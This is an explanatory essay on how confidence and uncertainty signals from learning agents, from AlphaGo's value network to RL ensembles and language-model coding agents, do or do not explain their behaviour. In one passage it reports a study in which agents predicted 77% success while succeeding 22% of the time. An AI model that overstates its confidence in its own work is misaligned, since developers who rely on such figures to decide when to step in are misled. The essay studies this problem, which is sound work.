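# Confidence and uncertainty displays as explanations of what learning agents do

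## What a confidence display shows and what would make it an explanation

A learning agent is a computer system that has learned, from examples or practice, to take a series of actions in an environment to complete a task. Examples include programs that play Go, robots that pack parts, and language models that write and run code. Many agents also produce a figure that people take as a measure of how sure the agent is. A Go program may give its chance of winning, and a coding agent may say, when asked, that it is 80% sure its repair works. Developers use such figures to decide when to step in. They also consult them after something has gone wrong to try to learn why the agent acted as it did, which requires much more information than how sure it was.

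### AlphaGo's fourth game

On 13 March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo lost the fourth game of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, after winning the first three. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, but Lee played a wedge in the centre at move 78, AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and it resigned after 180 moves (Hassabis, 2016). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had written on Twitter that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and did not realise its error until move 87. He then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the program's value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016).

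A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action, and a value estimate is the agent's prediction of how well things will go from the present situation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which has a neural network for each. Both take in the board. The policy network gives a probability for every legal move, and the value network predicts the winner with a single number. AlphaGo's working policy combines the two networks with a search. The program simulates many continuations from the current position, and in each position s along the way it takes the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average evaluation of the positions that move has led to so far. The bonus u is larger for moves with higher policy-network probability and shrinks as the search revisits them. Each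 new position at the end of a continuation gets a score that mixes the value network's output with the result of a fast simulated game. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

The developers could use the value network's record to tell when the failure happened. The network's output was still high when AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, and it fell at move 87, four of the program's own turns later. This rules out some explanations, such as that AlphaGo took a gamble at move 79 because it was behind. Anyone who wants to replay the failure also knows to start between Lee's wedge and move 87.

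It gave them no reason for the move. "We're not sure what happened yet," Hassabis said afterwards, as Inverse reported. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, described senior members of the team still trying to understand the mistake the day after the game, with help from Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match. By then Redmond was convinced that Lee's famous move did not work. If he was right, 70% may have been a fair figure for the position after Lee's move and wrong only for the position after AlphaGo's reply, but the percentage alone cannot show whether that was the case.

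Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, promised that a talk in June would give "the status and conclusion of our investigation", according to a post in the forum thread *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*. Huang's slide listed two possible causes, both phrased as questions, according to a listener's notes in another thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, which wineandgolover (2016) began. Perhaps the answer lay too deep in the tree for the search to find, or perhaps the value network was weak there because its training set held too few similar positions. Huang reported that the latest version had fixed the problem. In a later interview in Communications of the ACM, *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, David Silver, who led the work on the algorithm, called such failures "delusions", meaning persistent holes in the program's evaluation. The team had started with a set of 100 delusional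 positions, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, after enough training, got every one of them right. More training could therefore fix the failures without anyone establishing which of Huang's two possible causes was correct.

### Signals, displays and what people ask of them

The 70% was converted from the value network's output. Silver and colleagues trained the network on finished games scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so on that scale an even position is 0 and a 70% chance of winning is 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3). The 0.4 is a confidence signal, which is any quantity that someone reads from an agent, or that the agent states, and takes as a measure of how sure the agent is. "70%" in a tweet is a confidence display, the form in which the signal reaches a person. A bar, a colour or the words "comfortably ahead" could have displayed the same signal.

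This display omitted what the forecast was about. AlphaGo's value network learned from games in which the policy network played both sides, so its output estimates how often the player to move would win if the policy network took over for both players. The estimate does not account for how Lee Sedol plays.

Designing a confidence display involves many choices about what to show. Silver and colleagues used six boards to illustrate a single move from AlphaGo's informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. The boards show the value network's winning percentage for each possible next position, the search's action values from the value network alone, the same values from simulated games alone, the policy network's probabilities, the share of search visits each move received, and the line of play the search expected to follow. A viewer who saw only one of the six would come away with a different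 idea of what AlphaGo was sure of and how sure it was.

A developer puzzled by a move may want to know whether the choice was close. The policy network's probabilities and the share of search visits bear on this because they compare actions with one another, whereas a value estimate predicts whether the agent will succeed. The choice can be close even when the value estimate is 99%, as in a won position where a dozen moves all keep the win. The agent can also pick a move with near certainty at a value of 5%, if the position is lost and only that move leaves a slim chance.

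The developer may also want to know whether the situation was unfamiliar to the agent, and none of the six boards shows this. The value network returned a number after move 78, as it did after every other move, with no indication of how many similar positions it had trained on. The odds of a human playing a move don't show whether the network can evaluate the resulting position. Google put those odds at 1 in 10,000 for both move 78 and move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo played move 37 itself and went on to win that game.

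Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the task, so more training data would not remove it. Watching more tosses of a fair coin, for example, does not make anyone better at calling the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the agent has not learned, so more data could reduce it, just as a new waiter learns within a week what a regular customer drinks. Huang's suspicion that the agent had seen too few similar positions was about epistemic uncertainty, which the display did not show.

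The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than it looks. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner with two hypotheses left for a yes-or-no question, "always yes" and "always no". Its epistemic uncertainty is the greatest possible if measured by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree, but almost zero if measured by how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. With a conversational agent, the boundary can also shift during the task, because the uncertainty from an ambiguous request seems irreducible only until the agent asks what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather have such an agent tell the user the source of its doubt, the options, and the information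 that would resolve it. Developers can still use the distinction to sort problems roughly at first, because a gap in learning calls for more training and an ambiguous task calls for a clearer instruction.

### Transparency and reasons

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argue that confidence figures help people understand a machine-learning system even though they are not explanations. They observe that most research on transparency had concentrated on explainability, the attempt to give reasons for a model's behaviour. Their running example is a tool that helps doctors diagnose breast cancer. A doctor who can see which test results drove the diagnosis has reasons for it, but still does not know whether the model had data on enough similar patients to be trusted. An uncertainty estimate can help the doctor judge this, so they propose it as a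 complementary form of transparency. They add that an estimate that does not match how often the model is right misinforms people and makes the model no more transparent.

A confidence figure gives no reasons. AlphaGo's 70% would have looked the same whether the search had stopped too early or the value network had never learned such positions. Bhatt and colleagues can accept this, since they call uncertainty "complementary", and where they want reasons they add CLUE, a method for finding which input features are responsible for a model's uncertainty, so that people can check them against their own intuitions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) attempts something similar for a Go program's score, tracing the value network's estimate of White's advantage to interactions among particular stones. Such methods identify something on the board or in the patient's record,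 which a percentage alone does not.

A confidence figure does explain an action, though, when the rule that produced the action takes the figure as its input. In the medical example, Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the system reports whichever diagnosis has the lower expected loss. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected loss is 100p for reporting "healthy" and 1 − p for reporting "cancer". The system therefore reports cancer whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A patient with a 3% risk gets a report of cancer, which looks absurd until the patient learns the 3% and the threshold. These explain the report, but not why the model arrived at 3%. Similarly, if an agent hands over to a person whenever its estimated chance of error passes 5%, that estimate explains the handover.

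In AlphaGo, the link between the confidence figure and the choice of move is looser. The search averaged value-network outputs over many imagined positions, and its choice between moves depended on the differences between those averages and on the policy network's preferences. A single figure for the whole position therefore doesn't show why move 79 was chosen over the alternatives.

The diagnostic tool also makes one prediction per patient, whereas an agent leaves a trajectory, the full record of its observations, actions and results in one attempt at a task. Confidence in each step does not determine confidence in the whole attempt. If a task has two steps and each succeeds in nine runs out of ten, 90% of the runs succeed when both failures fall in the same run, but only 80% do when they fall in different runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*,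 treat the problem formally for agents built on large language models and argue that one score for a whole run is too coarse to represent its unreliability. They had to build largely on methods developed for other settings, because most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single questions and answers, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) complain in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*.

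### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Before a developer uses a confidence signal as an explanation, it helps to know how well the signal predicts success. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, so that actions given 70% confidence succeed 70% of the time when calibration is perfect. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks successes above failures, regardless of the exact confidence values. An agent can have either property without the other, and three measures are commonly used to assess them.

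Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group g by its share of the N predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average confidence_g − success rate_g|

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and the score responds to calibration and discrimination together:

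Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Suppose four of ten runs of a coding task succeed. One agent, "Flat", reports 40% confidence of success on every run. Another, "Sorted", reports 90% on each run that turns out to succeed and 80% on each that turns out to fail.

| | Flat | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 40% | 84% |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
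| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.388 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer choose which runs to check. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that gives every patient the average rate of the disease. Sorted ranks all 24 pairs of a success and a failure correctly, so a reviewer with time for six runs could start with the lowest confidence and find all six failures. Yet its average confidence is 44 points too high. Its ECE is 52 points, because confidence is 80 points too high on the six failures and 10 points too low on the four successes. ECE averages the sizes of these errors across runs, while a plain average lets them partly cancel. If the developer had put 80% and 90% into one wide group, the ECE would have been 44 points, so a reported ECE means little unless the reader knows how the confidence levels were grouped.

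Flat has the better Brier score, but Sorted's fault is easy to repair. If we read every 90 as 100 and every 80 as 0, its Brier score on these ten runs falls to zero, though we would need fresh runs to test whether the correction holds. Relabelling can't do the same for Flat, because it gives every run the same number. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) therefore reports calibration and discrimination separately for agents' trajectories. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a milder version of Sorted's problem, concluding that its agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but can't be read as probabilities without recalibration. Overconfidence is a common finding. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted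 a 77% success rate.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed signal reflects the internal state or process that produced the behaviour, and nothing in the table measures it. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score are calculated only from the confidence and the outcome. Suppose a colleague who has watched the coding agent for months writes down the 90s and 80s for each run without looking inside the agent. The AUROC would still be 1, but the numbers would reflect nothing in the agent. AlphaGo's value network, by contrast, directly helped choose moves, so its output reflected something that drove the play, even though it stayed high through a losing mistake. When a coding agent gives 80% for a repair it has already made, that number could be like AlphaGo's output or like the colleague's numbers, and we can't tell which from the agent's success rate.

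## Confidence signals from reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and gradually changes its policy to increase its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Most agents trained this way cannot say in words how sure they are, so developers take numbers from the agents' networks or logs. The training algorithm determines which numbers are available. Some algorithms produce a probability for each action, as in AlphaGo's policy network. Others produce an action value Q(s, a), the return the agent predicts if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Some produce a distribution of possible returns.

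### Action probabilities and action values

An agent that spreads its choices over many actions seems less sure than one that always picks the same action. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, measure this spread with evenness, the entropy of the action distribution divided by the largest value it could take. If there are N actions and p_i is the share of action i, then

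evenness = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln N

where the sum skips any action with a share of zero. Evenness is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and 1 when it takes all N equally often. It belongs to a set of "interestingness elements", statistics that Sequeira and Gervasio use to choose short video clips of an agent for people to watch.

Sequeira and Gervasio calculate p_i by dividing the number of times the agent took an action in a state by the number of times it visited that state. The analyst can count during training, testing or both, but counts from training reflect the agent's past behavior as well as its present policy. Suppose an agent tries four actions equally often on its first 100 visits to a state, then settles on one of them for the next 100. The counts are 125, 25, 25 and 25, which gives an evenness of 0.77, although the present policy has an evenness of 0. Sequeira and Gervasio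 see this as a merit, because the counts preserve a record of situations that were hard to learn. But it can mislead a developer who wants to know why the agent did something odd yesterday, because the high evenness may come from exploration that ended long before.

The counts also depend on the exploration schedule. Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents on a version of the arcade game Frogger, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature that fell from about 20 towards 0.05. If one of four actions is worth 1 more than each of the others, evenness is almost 1 at the starting temperature and almost 0 at the final one, even though the action values haven't changed.

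IxDRL, a later toolkit (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), takes the action probabilities directly from the trained policy at each step, without using the history. Its confidence score is 1 − 2 × evenness, so it ranges from −1 for a perfectly even policy to 1 for a policy that assigns all the probability to one action.

Action probabilities don't show how much depends on the choice. For that a developer can look at the gap between action values, and IxDRL's "riskiness" measure aims at the same thing. Sequeira and Gervasio say it is best computed as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. Their own implementation uses an algorithm that learns probabilities and no action values, so it substitutes

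riskiness = 2 × (p_1 − p_2) − 1

where p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of the two likeliest actions. The two versions can give opposite answers. If two moves are safe, two are fatal and the policy splits evenly between the safe ones, the gap in values is large but p_1 − p_2 is zero, so the substitute takes its lowest value. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that it may help to find a single action that is much less likely than the rest, but with more than two actions the least likely one does not enter the formula.

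AlphaGo's value estimate could be converted to a percentage chance of winning because a game of Go ends in a win or a loss. The Frogger agents received a reward of 5,000 for reaching a lily pad and usually a penalty of 200 for dying, so their value estimates can't be read as a chance of success. The IxDRL toolkit rescales each value between the lowest and highest in a batch of test runs. A score of 1 therefore marks the highest value estimate in the batch, even if the agent failed in every run. IxDRL also tracks the slope of the value estimate over the last few steps, which would have picked out move 87 in AlphaGo's fourth game.

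### Spread of returns and disagreement between networks

A prediction of only the average return doesn't distinguish a certain return of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes these cases by predicting the probability of each possible return. For each action, IxDRL's agent for Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, assigns probabilities to 51 values between −10 and 10. The width of such a distribution is a common estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

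IxDRL condenses the distribution into a "stochasticity" score. It first computes D, an index of dispersion that is 0 when all the probability sits on one value and 1 when half sits on the lowest value and half on the highest. The score is the average over actions of

1 − 4 × |D − 0.5|

This peaks when D is 0.5, as it is for a roughly flat distribution. As published, the formula therefore gives −1 both to a guaranteed return and to a coin toss between the best and worst possible outcomes, which is the gamble a developer would most want to notice.

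How random a game appears to an agent also depends on what the agent can see. Breakout itself has little randomness, but Sequeira and Gervasio found the highest stochasticity in runs where the ball had got above the wall and was knocking out bricks from behind. They suppose that rewards kept arriving at moments that looked alike to the agent, so it learned to treat their timing as random.

Epistemic uncertainty needs a different reading, and the usual one comes from an ensemble. The developer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points, often on different random samples of the data. Where training data are plentiful the networks have to fit the same facts and end up close together. Where data are thin, little holds them together. The networks may predict returns, or they may predict the next state of the environment. IxDRL does the latter for its "familiarity"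 score:

familiarity = 1 − (2/K²) × Σ d(i, j)

Here K is the number of networks, d(i, j) is the distance between the next states that networks i and j predict, and the sum runs over all pairs. The score is 1 when all the networks predict the same next state.

A single ensemble can estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) tests an ensemble in which every network predicts an average return and a spread around it. The mean of the spreads is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the averages is the epistemic estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same division for a driving agent, but with less computation because several output heads share one network. It treats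 the spread of predicted returns as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement among the heads as epistemic uncertainty.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) warns that variance across value networks does not by itself distinguish irreducible noise from a real change in conditions. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the size of this variance also depends on the task. A raw figure is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know what is normal for that agent.

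### A four-action example

A hypothetical robot can move in four directions. Three networks each estimate the chance of success after each move. The robot averages the three estimates for each move and takes the highest average as its value estimate, which is 0.6 in all four situations below. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the three estimates for a move, averaged over the four moves.

| Situation | Action probabilities | Evenness | IxDRL confidence | IxDRL riskiness | Best minus worst value | Disagreement |
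|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, all moves equally good | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.997 | −0.99 | −0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Room unlike any in training | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.997 | −0.99 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ledge, two safe moves and two fatal | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Doorway, one move clearly better | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

On the open floor, all three networks give every move a 0.6 chance. In the new room, their estimates for each move are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which also average 0.6, though which network gives which estimate varies by move. The action probabilities, the gap in values and the value estimate are therefore the same in both places. Only the disagreement among the networks shows that more training would help in the new room and not on the open floor.

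The ledge has the lowest riskiness score in the table, even though half the moves there are fatal. At the doorway, the policy assigns 85% probability to one move, but its confidence score is only 0.15, so IxDRL's confidence can't be read as a probability.

In Sequeira and Gervasio's experiments, an agent very skillfully controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves forward by jumping. The agent's confidence averaged −0.8, using a measure of dispersion suited to continuous forces, while its familiarity was close to 1. The low confidence was harmless, since confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot made little difference. A developer who saw only the average might have trained the agent further when it didn't need it.

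### Detecting unfamiliar states

The example depends on the assumption that the networks disagree in the new room. Researchers have tested this assumption by training an agent under one set of conditions, changing them, and checking whether its uncertainty is higher in the new states than in the old ones.

Early results with ensembles were encouraging. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained agents to walk from the left room of a small grid to a goal in the right room, then moved the starting points and goals step by step towards the opposite sides. They flagged a state as unfamiliar when its uncertainty exceeded the training average by more than one standard deviation. They scored the flags with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that get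 a flag, and is 1 when both are perfect. Ensembles of ten output heads scored between 0.674 for the smallest change and 0.958 for the largest change scored. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they moved the landing pad and got scores of up to 0.903. The agents' returns fell as the uncertainty rose.

Dropout did badly in the same tests. This method, which needs less computation, runs one network many times, switches off random units on each run, and uses the spread of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and never passed 0.484 in LunarLander, with no clear relation to the size of the change. At one point the dropout uncertainty fell sharply although the agent was doing worse. Drawing on work on image classifiers, Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the versions of the network produced by dropout are too similar for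 differences in their outputs to be a useful measure of uncertainty.

Charpentier and colleagues ran a seemingly easier test, replacing the observations with random noise at every step in LunarLander and two simpler control tasks. Ensembles and dropout were poor at telling this noise from normal states, while deep kernel learning and evidential networks did very well. The latter two methods tie their uncertainty to how far an input lies from the training data, so it has to grow on noise. Nothing forces the members of an ensemble to disagree on extreme inputs, since they can all extrapolate in the same direction.

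The two studies probably reached different conclusions about ensembles because they tested different kinds of novelty. The grid states were new arrangements of familiar objects, while the noise was unlike anything the networks had received. The ensembles also differed in design, one using heads on shared layers and the other using separate networks, so the kind of novelty may not be the whole reason.

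The evenness of an agent's action probabilities is a weaker guide to novelty than either study's best method. Charpentier and colleagues note that standard policy networks provably become overconfident on extreme inputs, so an agent may put nearly all its probability on one action when its camera has failed. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested how well action entropy, a measure of evenness, detects new levels in CoinRun, a platform game that generates endless levels. They trained agents on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. AUROC here is the chance that a random state from a new level has higher action entropy than a random state from a training level. Its median was 0.63 for the finished policies and 0.74 for the same policies after their first training update. The signal got worse as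 the agents improved, perhaps because training discards general features of the scene that don't help to win. Many training algorithms also reward a policy for keeping its actions random, which makes its action probabilities more even in all states.

Recent benchmarks use faults closer to those that a deployed robot might meet. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests a LunarLander agent with nine of them, including noisy sensors, delayed observations and an engine that sticks. Disagreement between networks that predict the next state detected the faults with an average AUROC of 0.720. A method that compares an ensemble's predictions with the state that followed reached 0.874. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) covers six environments and four faults. In those tests,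 disagreement scored 0.864, the prediction error of a single network scored 0.911, and the best method, which also checks predictions against observations, scored 0.958. Three of the four faults corrupt the recorded observations, and such faults are mostly easy to catch, so the rise from 0.720 to 0.864 does not show that ensembles have improved.

Uncertainty can also rise during an episode in which nothing goes wrong. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, faults begin a third of the way through an episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* also scored fault-free episodes as though a fault had begun at that point. Ensemble disagreement and four other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, when they should have scored 0.5 because there was no fault to detect. The benchmark therefore compares each suspect step with the same step of a normal episode. Developers can make the same comparison before concluding that rising uncertainty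 on a confidence display marks the start of a failure.

A more serious weakness of disagreement as a confidence signal is that it can fall when predictions get worse. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block and plans with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after each action. They trained three such networks and made the floor slippery in the middle of a run, so the block kept sliding when it should have stopped. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times normal. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal, more than any physical change did.

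To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak altered the three camera frames that the networks receive. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all sign of how the block was moving, but changed the prediction error by a few percent at most. Substituting frames from another run raised the error by 6 to 65%. So the networks used what was in the scene but almost none of the block's motion, which is where a slippery floor shows. In training, the block moved only while the robot touched it, so its motion added no information beyond the current frame and the action. None of the networks represents friction, so a slippery floor doesn't make their predictions disagree, and Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help.

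The experiment covers one task and three networks that had much less training than the published model they copy, although the published model made equally little use of motion. Under normal conditions, disagreement identified the quarter of one-step-ahead predictions with the largest errors at an AUROC of 0.80. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) raises a similar worry about driving, where the networks may agree about everything in view while a hidden vehicle approaches. High disagreement is some evidence that a state is unfamiliar, but low disagreement doesn't rule out that the world has changed in a way the networks never learned to represent.

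The slippery floor did double the error between predictions and what followed. IxDRL has a similar measure for returns, "incongruity", which adds the latest reward to the discounted value of the new state and subtracts the value the agent had predicted a step earlier. A robot can't use such measures to decide whether to take a step, because they require the step's outcome. They suit a developer investigating a failure, because the log already contains the next observation for every step but the last.

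### Which parts of the observation make the agent unsure

None of these signals shows what in the scene makes the agent unsure. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method that attributes uncertainty to individual parts of the observation, such as the squares of a game board. The method hides some squares, predicts from the rest how uncertain the return would be, and repeats this for every possible selection of squares.

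The method splits the variance of the return G in two. If O is the full observation, o_C the visible part and a the action, then

Var(G | o_C, a) = Var(Q(O, a) | o_C) + E[Var(G | O, a) | o_C]

The first term on the right, observational uncertainty, measures how much the predicted return would vary with the contents of the hidden squares. It is zero when the whole board is visible. The other term, inherent uncertainty, is what remains even then, for instance because the opponent plays at random.

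Seeing a hidden square can reduce observational uncertainty but increase inherent uncertainty. Suppose a board has one hidden square, and the return is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The square is equally likely to be good for the agent, giving a 90% chance of winning, or bad, giving 30%. The overall chance is 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two predictions each differ from their average by 0.3, so the observational part is 0.3² = 0.09. The inherent part is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. Seeing the square removes the observational part. The inherent part falls to 0.09 if the square is good but rises to 0.21 if it is bad, because the rest of the game is then harder to predict.

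With many squares, the effect of revealing one depends on which others are already visible. EXPOSURE averages this effect over every order in which the squares could appear. The average is the square's Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing credit. The method also attributes the entropy of the agent's belief about the hidden squares, which takes into account all the plausible ways of filling them in, including those that lead to the same return.

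Most earlier attempts at such explanations used a separate network trained to imitate the agent on partly hidden boards, so strictly speaking they explained that network rather than the agent. EXPOSURE's agent learns from partly hidden boards during training, and the same network chooses its moves and produces the explanations. This brings the explanation closer to the process that produced the behaviour, but the agent always acts on the full board and does not directly use its predictions for partial boards to choose a move.

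Farhadyar and colleagues tested EXPOSURE on tic-tac-toe and on Minesweeper with a 4 × 4 board and three mines, which are small enough to compute the exact Shapley values. They report rank correlations with the exact answers, where 1 means the same order of importance:

- In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, EXPOSURE reached 0.64 for observational uncertainty, 0.69 for inherent uncertainty and 0.76 for the entropy of the belief.
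- Against a strong opponent that occasionally made random moves, the figures were 0.42, 0.85 and 0.56.
- In Minesweeper it reached 0.82 for inherent uncertainty and 0.59 for the entropy of the belief.

EXPOSURE outperformed both competing methods on observational and inherent uncertainty in all three settings. Against the strong opponent, for example, the better competing method scored 0.23 for observational uncertainty and 0.65 for inherent uncertainty. The 0.42 is still a modest correlation, and a developer who relied on that map would often rank the squares in the wrong order.

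On one tic-tac-toe board, the square that most reduced inherent uncertainty held a weak move by the random opponent. A developer can check such an attribution against the rules of the game. What counts as inherent uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. In Minesweeper, the only randomness is where the mines lie, but the agent cannot see them even with every feature of its observation available, so EXPOSURE treats their positions as inherent uncertainty.

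Farhadyar and colleagues state three limits. Ranking the squares correctly does not show that the variances are calibrated, which they did not test. The exact values they compare against also start from the agent's own predictions of return and variance, so a high correlation means that EXPOSURE divided the predicted uncertainty well, whether or not the prediction was right. The method also needs approximations for larger observations, since even the 16 squares of the small Minesweeper board allow 65,536 selections. Neither part of the variance is epistemic, because a perfectly trained agent would still have observational uncertainty whenever squares were hidden. In a room unlike any in its training, an agent with EXPOSURE could produce a detailed map of the sources of its uncertainty without any sign that its training had not prepared it to make predictions there.

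## Confidence signals from language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model acts by writing text, including the commands that call its tools. Developers can therefore ask it how sure it is, look for doubt in its reasoning, or have it write the same step several times and compare the results.

Suppose a coding agent maintains a program that reads bank statements and prints monthly reports. It has to choose a file to edit in three hypothetical situations:

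- "Two files": a user complains that payments from 3 April appear under 4 March. The fault could lie in reader.py, which reads the dates, or in settings.py, which specifies their format. The agent picks each file half the time.
- "Two phrasings": the user makes the same complaint, but the agent always picks reader.py. Its command begins with "edit" half the time and with "modify" the other half, and both words do the same thing.
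- "Ambiguous request": the user writes only "use day-first dates". This could mean the dates that the program reads, which reader.py handles, or the dates that it prints, which printer.py handles. The agent picks each file half the time.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reading the probabilities of the chosen tokens takes almost no extra computation, but the model's provider has to expose them. Zhang and colleagues record these probabilities for every step of an agent's run, and they tested only models whose providers expose them, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

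The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In "Two files", the word "edit" is certain and the file name has a probability of 0.5, so the command gets 0.5. In "Two phrasings", the first word has a probability of 0.5 and the file name is certain, so the command also gets 0.5. To tell the two situations apart, a developer has to find the uncertain token. Averaging the token probabilities makes this harder. If nine of a command's ten tokens are certain and the tenth has a probability of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.93, so an even choice between two files looks like 93% confidence.

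*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by measuring entropy over actions instead of tokens. Its agent, an 8-billion-parameter model that handles customer service for a simulated shop, can call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. The paper uses the token probabilities to compute the probability of each of these 17 actions and then their entropy. This is evenness without the division by ln N, so it ranges from 0 to ln 17, or 2.83. With normal tool results, the median entropy was about 0.005 at the step studied. *EGSS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, whose choice of tool is nearly certain at most steps and uncertain at a few. Entropy over tools would miss the doubt in "Two files", though, because the agent uses the same editing tool either way.

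The uncertainty can also arise earlier in the text. Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it. If the reasoning favors reader.py in half of the runs and settings.py in the other half, the file name that follows may get a probability of 0.99 in both cases.

A developer can get a signal that tracks correctness more closely by showing the model a question with its proposed answer and reading the probability the model gives to the token "True". This method, called P(True), requires one short extra call. In "Two phrasings", it could give both commands the same high score because it doesn't measure how likely the wording was.

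### Agreement among repeated samples

A developer who has only the agent's text can run the same step several times, starting each run before the reasoning, and check how often the agent does the same thing. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restarts a coding agent from a recorded point in a run, groups its next actions by tool and target file, and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten samples that split evenly in "Two files" have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, while ten samples in "Two phrasings" have an entropy of 0. Letting each sample run to the end of the task takes much more compute. In the paper, 1,901 such continuations took 12.7 hours.

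Agreement between a few samples is weak evidence of confidence. If an agent is evenly split between two files, two samples name the same file half the time, and five samples all do so about 6% of the time. Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Skip the Compressor*, ask GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 twice which files a repair must change, then show the model the files that both answers name, along with short excerpts from others. The two models resolved 43.7% and 46.7% of 300 recent software issues this way, more than with any of eight other methods of selecting or shortening the code. But a single answer cut to the same number of files did about as well, so the gain probably came from choosing few files rather than from the agreement.

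Samples can also agree on a mistake. If the fault in "Two phrasings" lies in settings.py, all ten samples name the wrong file.

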